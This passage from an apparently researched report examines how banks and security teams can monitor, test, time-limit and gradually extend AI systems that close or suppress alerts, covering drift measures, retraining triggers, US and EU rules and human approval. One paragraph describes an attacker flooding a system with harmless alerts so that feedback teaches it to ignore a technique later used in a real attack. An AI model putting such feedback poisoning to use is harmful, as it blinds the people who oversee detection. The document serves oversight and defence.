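A bank can also plant cases it knows are real, such as old laundering cases with the names and dates changed. A security team can stage a harmless attack on its own network. For any system that makes automated decisions about alerts, Ndichu and colleagues recommend regular tests of this kind, with staff acting as attackers.

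Planted cases require far fewer checks than random sampling because every one deserves action. If the AI keeps all of 59 planted cases, recall on similar cases is at least 95%, by the same formula used for tests before launch. A random sample would need about 1,800 clean checks to support the same figure. But planted cases represent only the methods the bank already knows about, so the bank could pass the test every month while missing every case that uses a new method. The bank must also keep planted cases out of its training data and its reports to the authorities.

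If investigators search the removal records after each police inquiry or intrusion, they can find methods that nobody thought to include in the planted test cases. The Dutch Banking Association also lists client complaints, supervisors' reviews and publications by financial intelligence units as sources of feedback. Cases found in these ways are not a random sample, so the bank should not use them to calculate a miss rate, but one confirmed case is enough to show that a gap exists.

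The bank can spot some warning signs without investigating alerts, by comparing the share of each category that the AI removes with the share it removed at validation. If the AI used to remove 20% of the alerts about student accounts and now removes 75%, the change will be obvious within days, long before a random sample finds a missed case. The cause may be harmless, such as a new payment app that sets off an old rule, so someone has to check. HKMA reports that some banks review their monitoring systems every 12 to 24 months, and also after events such as a surge in alerts, a new product or a newly discovered laundering method.

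A bank can also watch for drift in the data that goes into the model. The Dutch Banking Association describes a common measure, the Population Stability Index (PSI). An analyst divides a feature's values into bands and compares each band's current share, *a*, with its earlier share, *b*:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum (a-b)\ln\frac{a}{b}$$

If small payments made up 20% of alerts at validation and make up 35% now, they contribute 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20), or 0.084, to the PSI. The remaining alerts contribute 0.031, for a total of about 0.115. The Association says a bank should treat a high value as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a problem, because ordinary behaviour also changes with the seasons.

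The more serious weakness for an AI that removes alerts is that PSI responds to changes in common types of alerts but barely to changes in rare ones. If the number of real student-account cases doubled from 80 to 160 among 100,000 alerts, the PSI would be less than 0.001, even if the bank could identify those cases directly. Launderers can also change their methods without altering any of the features the bank tracks. A stable PSI is therefore weak evidence that the AI still catches what it caught at validation.

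### REFINE's two triggers

Organisations also need to decide in advance what result will make them act. REFINE, Chen and colleagues' system in which a language model revises its own instructions for closing security alerts, has two triggers for a new round of revision. The safety trigger starts a round immediately if people checking a sample of the alerts REFINE has closed find a single missed threat. The timeliness trigger starts one after a statistically significant fall in accuracy, for example to more than two standard deviations below its recent average.

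In either case, REFINE repeats its whole development process on a fresh set of alerts from the latest period.

The accuracy trigger suits the kind of drift that affected the password-theft alerts, where accuracy fell from 91% to 54%, partly because of unfamiliar but harmless programs. REFINE correctly dismissed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. Such a large fall in accuracy would set off the trigger, and revising the instructions could save analysts a good deal of work.

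But accuracy can hold steady while the AI starts to miss threats. On alerts about suspicious programs, REFINE's accuracy rose from 76% to 78% while its recall fell from 100% to 81%, so the accuracy trigger would not have fired. About one in seven of the later alerts that REFINE dismissed was a threat, so 20 random checks would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one. In live use, a smaller share of the dismissed alerts would be threats, because the researchers deliberately included as many threats as they could find, so the team would need a larger sample.

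How often the safety trigger fires depends on the sample size as well as the AI. At the example bank, where 1 removal in 1,000 is wrong, checking 500 removed alerts a year would set off the trigger in about two years out of five. Checking 3,000 would set it off about three times a year with the same AI. A manager who wanted fewer interruptions could check fewer alerts, so whoever sets the trigger should also fix the sample size.

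Chen and colleagues build each new version from the latest alerts because old examples go out of date. For example, an internet address that once signalled an attack becomes harmless after the company blocks it. However, the latest records contain few human verdicts on the kinds of alert that REFINE has been closing, which is the selective labels problem again. A rare threat may also be absent from the latest period, so the new version could pass without being tested on it. It would be safer to keep every confirmed miss as a test case until someone decides that it is obsolete.

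Their experiments did not test the triggers in live use, and other evidence about such feedback is scarce. Only nine of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed used real security-centre alerts or took place in working operations. They conclude that the field lacks a formal, auditable way to turn analysts' verdicts into changes to detection and suppression.

Any such process would have to guard against two dangers they name, which are suppression drift, where each round of feedback may remove a little more than the last, and a blind spot that an attacker controls. For example, an attacker could trigger hundreds of harmless alerts of one type, wait for analysts to dismiss them and for the system to learn from the dismissals, and then use the same technique in a real attack. An audit trail would let a reviewer see which verdicts led to a change and whether they all came from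 one source.

### What to do after finding a miss

REFINE's safety trigger counts any miss as a failure, whereas the example bank has accepted that its AI will miss some cases. With 3,000 random checks a year and an accepted miss rate of 0.1%, the bank expects about three misses a year. If the miss rate were still 0.1%, seven or more misses would occur in only about 3% of years, so the bank could reasonably conclude at seven that the rate has risen.

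The kinds of cases missed matter as well as the number. If three misses all involved student accounts, the bank should act at once, even though it would be within its overall limit. Student accounts make up 4% of the bank's reportable cases, so if misses were spread evenly, the chance of all three involving student accounts would be about 1 in 16,000.

The bank should start by sending that kind of alert back to people. If the AI removes 6,000 student-account alerts a year, this adds about 115 a week to the queue, which is manageable if the bank has kept some spare capacity. A bank that has cut its staff to match the shorter queue may be unable to respond, as U.S. Bank found when its tests revealed more cases than it could handle. The category should be broad at first, because nobody yet knows how far the problem extends, and the bank can narrow it later.

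Next, investigators should search past removals for similar cases. In a random sample of 3,000 out of 60,000, each miss represents about 20 among all removals, so about 19 others are probably still in the records. Investigators could find them by reading all 6,000 removed student-account alerts, but only one in 100 would be a missed case. They may be able to use the missed file to narrow the search, for example to accounts where small payments arrive from many senders and leave within a day. If this search returned 1,200 alerts that included 50 of the 60 missed cases, about 4% of those alerts would deserve a report, twice the share in the bank's original queue.

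The search should go back to the date when the AI, or the version responsible, began removing such alerts. If the bank suppressed the alerts, it must run an older detector over the raw data. The bank can add the cases it finds to the next model's training and test sets, but it cannot use them to estimate the miss rate because they are not a random sample.

Finally, the bank has to correct the AI and validate it again. The Dutch Banking Association says a drifted model must be retrained and "potentially re-validated", or decommissioned. But an AI that removes alerts should always be re-validated after retraining, because retraining can introduce new errors while fixing old ones, and no analyst would see the alerts it wrongly removed. The new version should pass validation on fresh cases, and ideally run in shadow mode for student accounts, before the bank lets it remove those alerts again.

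### Putting time limits on removal

The measures described so far depend on someone noticing a problem, whereas a time limit ends alert removal unless someone decides that it should continue.

ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing alarms in plants such as refineries, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, require the control system to be able to restore an alarm that an operator has shelved. The system must be able to do this automatically, for instance when a timer runs out, so that the alarm's return does not depend on the operator's memory. An AI that removes alerts is closer to a control system that suppresses alarms by its own logic. That kind of system restores an alarm when a plant condition ends, but the AI has no equivalent condition to bring an alert back.

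An organisation could apply the timer to the AI's permission to remove each kind of alert. The permission might last six months, and renewal would require recent evidence, such as a clean sample of a stated size. If the permission expired, people would review those alerts again. At SigmaHQ, by contrast, exclusions are permanent by default, and most are still in force after three years.

A bank could return each category of alert to full human review for one week at a time, on different dates. Returning every alert after a few hours, as refineries do with shelved alarms, would save no work. During the week for student accounts, analysts would review about 115 alerts that the AI would otherwise have removed. At a miss rate of 1%, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of them deserved a report.

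Time limits can fail if hundreds of permissions expire together, because analysts then face a flood of alerts and managers will be tempted to renew everything. Staggering the expiry dates helps. Renewal can also become a formality, like the approval of closures in batches of 500. To prevent this, the organisation can require whoever renews a permission to record how many removed alerts people have checked since the last renewal and what they found. If nobody has checked any, the permission should lapse.

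## Matching the rigour of checks to the reliance placed on the AI

Audits, planted cases and expiring permissions take investigators away from live alerts, so an organisation cannot apply them with equal rigour to every AI it uses. How much checking an AI needs depends on reliance, meaning how much the organisation counts on the AI's decision being right, given the other controls that would catch its errors.

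### What makes up reliance

For an AI that removes alerts, reliance has five parts: the share of alerts it removes, the harm from each miss, the chance that an independent control catches the miss, the time before a miss comes to light, and whether anyone can still undo the damage by then. Some of these fit into a rough formula for the harm to expect in a year:

$$\text{Expected harm}=N\times m\times(1-c)\times h$$

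Here *N* is the number of alerts removed, *m* is the miss rate among them, *c* is the share of misses that another control catches in time, and *h* is the average harm from a miss that nothing catches. For the example bank, *N* × *m* is 60 misses a year. If a separate quarterly review of customer accounts would catch 80% of them, 12 remain.

The bank can easily overstate *c*. If all 60 misses involve student accounts and the quarterly review finds only a quarter of such cases, 45 remain undetected instead of 12. The bank should therefore test the review on cases that the AI missed. A three-month shadow run would supply about 15 of these, few enough for someone to check whether the review caught each one.

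Removing a smaller share of alerts also limits the damage if the AI stops working properly. If its scores became random, the example bank would miss about 1,200 reportable cases a year by removing 60,000 alerts, but only about 200 by removing 10,000. AutoPap could file at most 25% of slides unread, which gave laboratories similar protection.

Misses also accumulate until someone notices them, so a bank that misses 60 cases a year because of a gap will miss 180 if the gap lasts three years.

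The formula leaves out reversibility, and it treats many small losses like one disaster of the same total size. Nobody can reliably estimate *h* for laundering. I would use the formula to compare two uses of the same AI, but not to decide whether either use is safe. A harm that is severe and permanent justifies heavy checks however rarely it occurs.

### One model in four uses

Suppose the example bank's model keeps making the same 60 mistakes a year while the bank changes how it uses the scores. In the last row of this table, the bank releases payments it was holding on suspicion of fraud if they score low, and 60 of the payments released each year are fraudulent.

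| Use of the score | What happens to the 60 cases | When mistakes come to light | Can the bank still act? | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks a queue that analysts finish every month | All reach an analyst, some of them late | Within a month | Usually | Light |
| Closes alerts, with an independent quarterly review behind it | The review finds 48, and 12 are lost | Within three months for the 48 | Often | Moderate |
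| Closes alerts, with nothing behind it | All are lost | Perhaps never | Rarely | Heavy |
| Releases held payments | The money leaves at once | Within days, if victims complain | Rarely | Heavy, before launch above all |

Different parts of reliance can support different levels of checking. The bank will probably hear about a stolen payment much sooner than about a missed money launderer, but by then it may be unable to recover the money. Monitoring can reveal such an error but not repair it, so the bank has to do more of its checking before launch.

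The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, ranks these uses similarly in a framework it published on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the framework's four illustrative risk tiers. Deciding what to do with money-laundering alerts is in the "high" tier, and releasing fraud holds is in the "critical" tier, which covers direct actions that are hard for a bank to reverse.

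Reliance on the AI can also rise without any change to the model. If the bank cancelled the quarterly review, the number of cases lost because of the AI would rise from 12 to 60 a year, although its test results would stay the same. The approval to close alerts should therefore list the controls it depends on and lapse if any of them is removed.

### The April 2026 guidance for American banks

The main American guidance on bank models also ties the rigour of checks to how a bank uses a model. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models.

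The agencies ask banks to judge a model's materiality by its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank might measure by the size of the portfolio affected. As for purpose, the agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps a bank meet regulatory requirements. A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that could make it material. A more material model needs "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight".

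The example bank's AI has the same purpose whether it ranks alerts or closes them. Closing gives it more exposure, because the bank then relies on the score alone to decide 60,000 alerts a year. The agencies also suggest further analysis and a review of existing controls when a bank extends a model beyond its original use, as it does when it starts closing alerts with a model it validated for ranking.

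Exposure roughly matches one part of reliance, the share of alerts removed, and purpose roughly matches another, the harm from each miss. The agencies address independent controls only indirectly, by telling banks to look for models that share data, assumptions or methods. Their factors for determining materiality do not include how long an error takes to show or the chance of reversing it.

Their definition of model risk also fits alert removal poorly. It covers "adverse financial consequences", but much of the harm from missed money laundering falls on victims of crime. Until a regulator fined it, a bank that read the definition narrowly could underestimate the risk of an AI that closes too many alerts.

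SR 26-2 has little legal force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that its practices become unsafe or unsound.

The guidance also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The consultancy Stout concludes in *Modernizing AML transaction monitoring model risk management* that basic rule-based alert thresholds may no longer count as models. That may spare banks some unnecessary paperwork, but simple rules can create serious gaps. For example, TD Bank's Zelle rules used no statistics and looked for payments above the service's own limits. A bank should still check whether its rules leave threats unmonitored, even if it no longer has to classify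 them as models.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It covers a conventional model that scores alerts, but not a language-model agent that investigates and closes them, as AIDA does. The November framework partly fills this gap for banks that the OCC supervises. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance applies to other models. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The framework creates no new requirements either, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

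The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, promised that the agencies would publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a different request, which the FDIC has published, about its examinations of banks' information technology.

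CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that bank examiners wanted banks to map their use of AI in areas such as customer checks and sanctions screening. By October, examiners were asking whether AI agents prioritise and respond to cyber threats, and whether people still take part in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

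### Does heavy governance delay better detection?

Banks have a serious argument for lighter checks. The Wolfsberg Group says that a bank's model specialists, compliance reviewers and auditors often examine the same monitoring model from similar angles and sometimes give its developers contradictory instructions. As a result, a model for a new risk takes "months instead of weeks" to introduce, and criminals can exploit that risk in the meantime. The Group wants banks to weigh the risk of using an imperfect model against the risk of detecting less crime without it.

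It also argues that financial-crime models should not be in the same risk tier as models that measure a bank's financial risks, because their errors do not threaten the bank's finances in the same way. It cites the 2021 American statement, which the agencies have since withdrawn, to support a flexible approach. The replacement also favours tailored checks, but it treats a model's role in meeting regulatory requirements as a reason to consider the model riskier. This is hard to reconcile with a lower tier for anti-money-laundering models.

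Some commentators see SR 26-2 as moving in the Group's direction. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reads it as recognising the risk of not using models. The agencies' own wording is milder. They call the continued use of models essential to keeping banks competitive, but do not mention crimes that a bank might miss without them.

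The Group's argument is persuasive for an AI that adds detection. Suppose a new detector would find 120 more reportable cases a year at the example bank. Delaying it by three months would leave 30 of those cases undetected. If the detector is useless, analysts will learn this within weeks from opening its false alarms, and the bank can switch it off.

This assumes that analysts have time for the extra alerts. If a bank's analysts can read only 40,000 alerts a year, reading 5,000 from a new detector means leaving 5,000 others unread. The detector then effectively removes alerts as well as adding them, so the bank should check the ones analysts no longer read.

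Delaying the use of an AI that removes alerts can also mean missing cases. If analysts with a shorter queue recognised 88% of the cases they saw instead of 79%, the example bank would find about 127 more cases a year, so a three-month delay would mean missing about 32. But if the AI's true recall were 80% instead of 97%, only 1,600 reportable cases would reach the analysts, who would find 1,408 of them, 172 fewer than without the AI.

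Unlike the useless detector, this AI would look like a success, because the queue would be shorter, a larger share of the remaining alerts would deserve a report, and nobody would see the 400 cases it had removed. A three-month validation that prevented three years of such losses would save more than 500 cases. The argument for deploying quickly is therefore much weaker when the bank cannot count on noticing a failure.

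The Group also says that a single model is not the central point of failure, because banks have several ways to find suspicious activity. That may be true of a bank's whole programme but not of a particular laundering method. Under the Group's own principle of concentration, a model becomes more material when a bank relies solely on it to cover a particular risk. By that principle, a bank should rigorously check how an AI that closes alerts handles every kind of case that no other control would catch.

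To save time, the Group proposes that when a bank extends an approved model to another country or business line, it test only what has changed, such as the data feeds. This would be risky for a model that removes alerts, because the customers change too, and with them the kinds of case the AI may miss. In the AITIC screening trial, the same program missed roughly five times as many cancers per cleared scan in tomosynthesis as in ordinary mammograms. A bank could reasonably reuse the technical review of a removal model, but it should measure recall again for each new group of customers.

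The complaint about duplicated reviews applies to both kinds of AI. When three teams repeat the same test of average accuracy, they use time that one of them could spend investigating removed alerts.

### Human approval as a safeguard

An organisation reluctant to let an AI close alerts can have it recommend closures for a person to approve. The OCC calls this human-in-the-loop control. With human-on-the-loop control, the AI acts independently while someone watches it and has the practical ability to intervene.

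National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that the degree of human involvement should depend on the AI's autonomy, the consequences of its actions and whether anyone can reverse them. The reviewer also needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject the AI's proposals. Crowell & Moring add that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether the oversight worked, and quote the framework's warning against "a nominal click".

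Even a conscientious reviewer may over-trust the AI and accept a recommendation they would have rejected if they had judged the case alone. To measure this, an experiment has to give people some wrong recommendations and compare their answers with those of people who see the same cases without advice. The closest trials in alert review and screening did not do this. In Bono's phishing trial, for example, the AI gave analysts no wrong recommendations.

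In AITIC, the AI-assisted radiologists read only the scans the AI scored as higher-risk. The trial therefore does not show how they would handle a cancer the AI called normal, which is the mistake that approval of closures is supposed to catch.

Reviewers working without AI also make many mistakes. Pairs of radiologists working unaided missed 21% of the known cancers in AITIC, and the security analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested got a sixth of their verdicts wrong. Someone who trusts a good AI too much may still do better overall than someone working alone. However, a reviewer's approval can improve the outcome only when the AI is wrong, so the reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether approval works.

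Suppose the example bank's AI recommends closing the 60,000 low-scoring alerts, 60 of which are reportable. If analysts spot the wrong recommendations as often as unaided analysts spot reportable cases, 79% of the time, they will catch 47 of the 60. If trusting the AI too much cuts that rate to 20%, they will catch 12. If they approve every recommendation, they will catch none. The bank will then miss the same cases as it would if it closed the alerts automatically, but it will also pay for 60,000 approvals and may believe that it doesn't need to audit them.

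Careful approval takes a lot of analysts' time. They would have to read about 1,280 alerts for each of the 47 cases they rescued, compared with about 63 for each case found in the original queue. Once the bank has good evidence that recall is 97%, it could probably use those hours better on the alerts that the AI leaves in the queue. Approval is more useful while the AI's quality is uncertain, because if recall turned out to be 80%, analysts who stayed attentive would rescue 316 of 400 cases.

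A bank can run the missing experiment itself. It could take 100 old laundering cases and plant them in the queue, 50 with an AI recommendation to close them and 50 with no recommendation. If analysts recognised 40 of the cases with no recommendation but only 15 of those with one, the advice would be making them miss more than half of the cases they would otherwise catch. The bank could then ask analysts to record a verdict before they see the AI's, although this would lose much of the time the AI saves.

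### Does European law require a person to close an alert?

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027, according to the software vendor Zyphe. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) lists the automated decisions that need "meaningful human intervention". These are decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or decrease a bank's checks on a customer.

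On the more natural reading, Article 76 does not require a person to approve each alert closure, because closing an alert is not on its list. One could argue that every closure is a decision to keep the customer, since the relationship continues afterwards. This seems strained, because almost anything a bank does short of closing an account lets the relationship continue, so the list would have little purpose.

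Decisions that follow from closing an alert may still need human involvement. If the bank's software lowered a customer's risk rating after several closed alerts, and the lower rating reduced the checks on that customer, a person would have to take a meaningful part in the decision. The same would apply if repeated alerts led the software to end the bank's relationship with the customer.

Article 76 is about the use of personal data, which helps to explain the gap. Its human-intervention rule covers decisions about how a bank treats its customers. If the AI wrongly closes an alert about a launderer, the launderer has no reason to complain, and the people harmed by the laundering are not party to the decision.

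Other parts of the regulation may limit automatic closing. In June 2026 the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, published draft guidelines on monitoring customers. According to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, banks would be allowed to close monitoring alerts automatically only if automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk indicator. Banks that materially change how they monitor would also need a documented process for transition and validation. AMLA planned to issue the final version in the last quarter of 2026.

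How many alerts a person must review depends on what "material" means. In the example bank's student-account alert, the fast withdrawal of money raised the score, but the small payments lowered it by more. On a strict reading, the fast withdrawal is a material risk indicator, so a person must review the alert. On a looser reading, the low final score shows that no material indicator remains. The strict reading would keep many more alerts in the queue, but it would also protect against wrongly dismissing an alert because a reassuring fact outweighed a suspicious one.

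### A staged approach

Neither the American guidance nor the European rules tell an organisation which checks to apply as it moves from ranking alerts to removing them. The two tables below synthesise the evidence from banks, security centres, hospitals and control rooms. No regulator has issued or endorsed them.

| Stage | Validation | Explanation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, with people reading the whole queue | Show that real cases reach people sooner than in the old order | Give the analyst the main reasons for the score | Track delays to real cases and count alerts that nobody opens |
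| Recommended closure, with a person deciding | Measure recall at the proposed threshold, and test reviewers with wrong recommendations | Show evidence for closing that the analyst can check | Track how often analysts overrule the AI, and keep planting wrong recommendations |
| Limited closing of chosen categories, with a cap and another control behind it | Set a limit on misses for each category, complete a shadow run, and test the other control on the AI's misses | Keep a full removal record | Investigate random closures, with extra checks where a gap seems likely |
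| Broad closing, with few other controls | Have an independent team repeat the tests, with enough real cases of each important kind | Add counts of removals by kind, and management's reasons for accepting the misses | Use larger samples and planted cases, and return each category to people for a week at a time |
| Suppression as the sole control | Run the unsuppressed detector on raw data, and investigate what it would have raised | Record the reason, owner and expiry date of each suppression, with the detector's version | Keep the raw data, repeat the unsuppressed run, and show people a random share of the hidden alerts |

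Each stage keeps the checks from the stages above it wherever they still apply. An organisation should move only one kind of alert at a time, because the AI may be ready to close alerts about salary payments long before it is ready to close those about student accounts.

| Stage | Move to the next stage if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Low-scoring alerts rarely prove real when analysts open them | The AI finds real cases no sooner than the old order did |
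| Recommended closure | Wrong recommendations stay within the agreed limit on fresh cases | Analysts approve most of the planted errors |
| Limited closing | Several renewals in a row rest on adequate samples, and the organisation could take the alerts back | Misses cluster in one kind of case, or the other control weakens |
| Broad closing | Misses do little harm, and raw data will survive for later checks | Misses exceed the limit, or nobody has completed the checks |
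| Suppression as the sole control | There is no further stage | A serious miss comes to light, or the raw data is no longer available |

If analysts approve most of the planted errors, the AI is already closing alerts in practice. If the AI goes back to only ranking alerts, analysts can read those alerts properly again, but only if there are enough analysts. Otherwise the organisation should accept that it is removing alerts and apply the checks required for closing them.

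The overstretched bank that ranks its queue but leaves 60,000 alerts unread belongs in the row for broad closing. Ranking in an emergency setting needs much stronger evidence than the first row lists.

An organisation that can store its alerts has little reason to move to the last stage, suppression, because closing an alert usually saves a reviewer as much work and leaves a better record. The main exceptions are settings where the alert itself does harm, as when an alarm distracts operators in an emergency. Even there, the system can often keep a log of the alerts it suppresses.

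Moving back is harder than it looks in the table, because people have to read the alerts that return. Suppose the example bank has enough analysts for 50,000 alerts a year, 10,000 more than the AI leaves in the queue. It can take back the 6,000 alerts about student accounts. But if it had to withdraw the AI altogether, 100,000 alerts would arrive and half would go unread. The bank could prepare by arranging temporary staff, or by closing no more alerts than it could take back. With its present staff, the second option would limit it to 10,000 removals a year instead of 60,000. It would then have to hire people for the rest, which would use up most of the savings from automatic closing.
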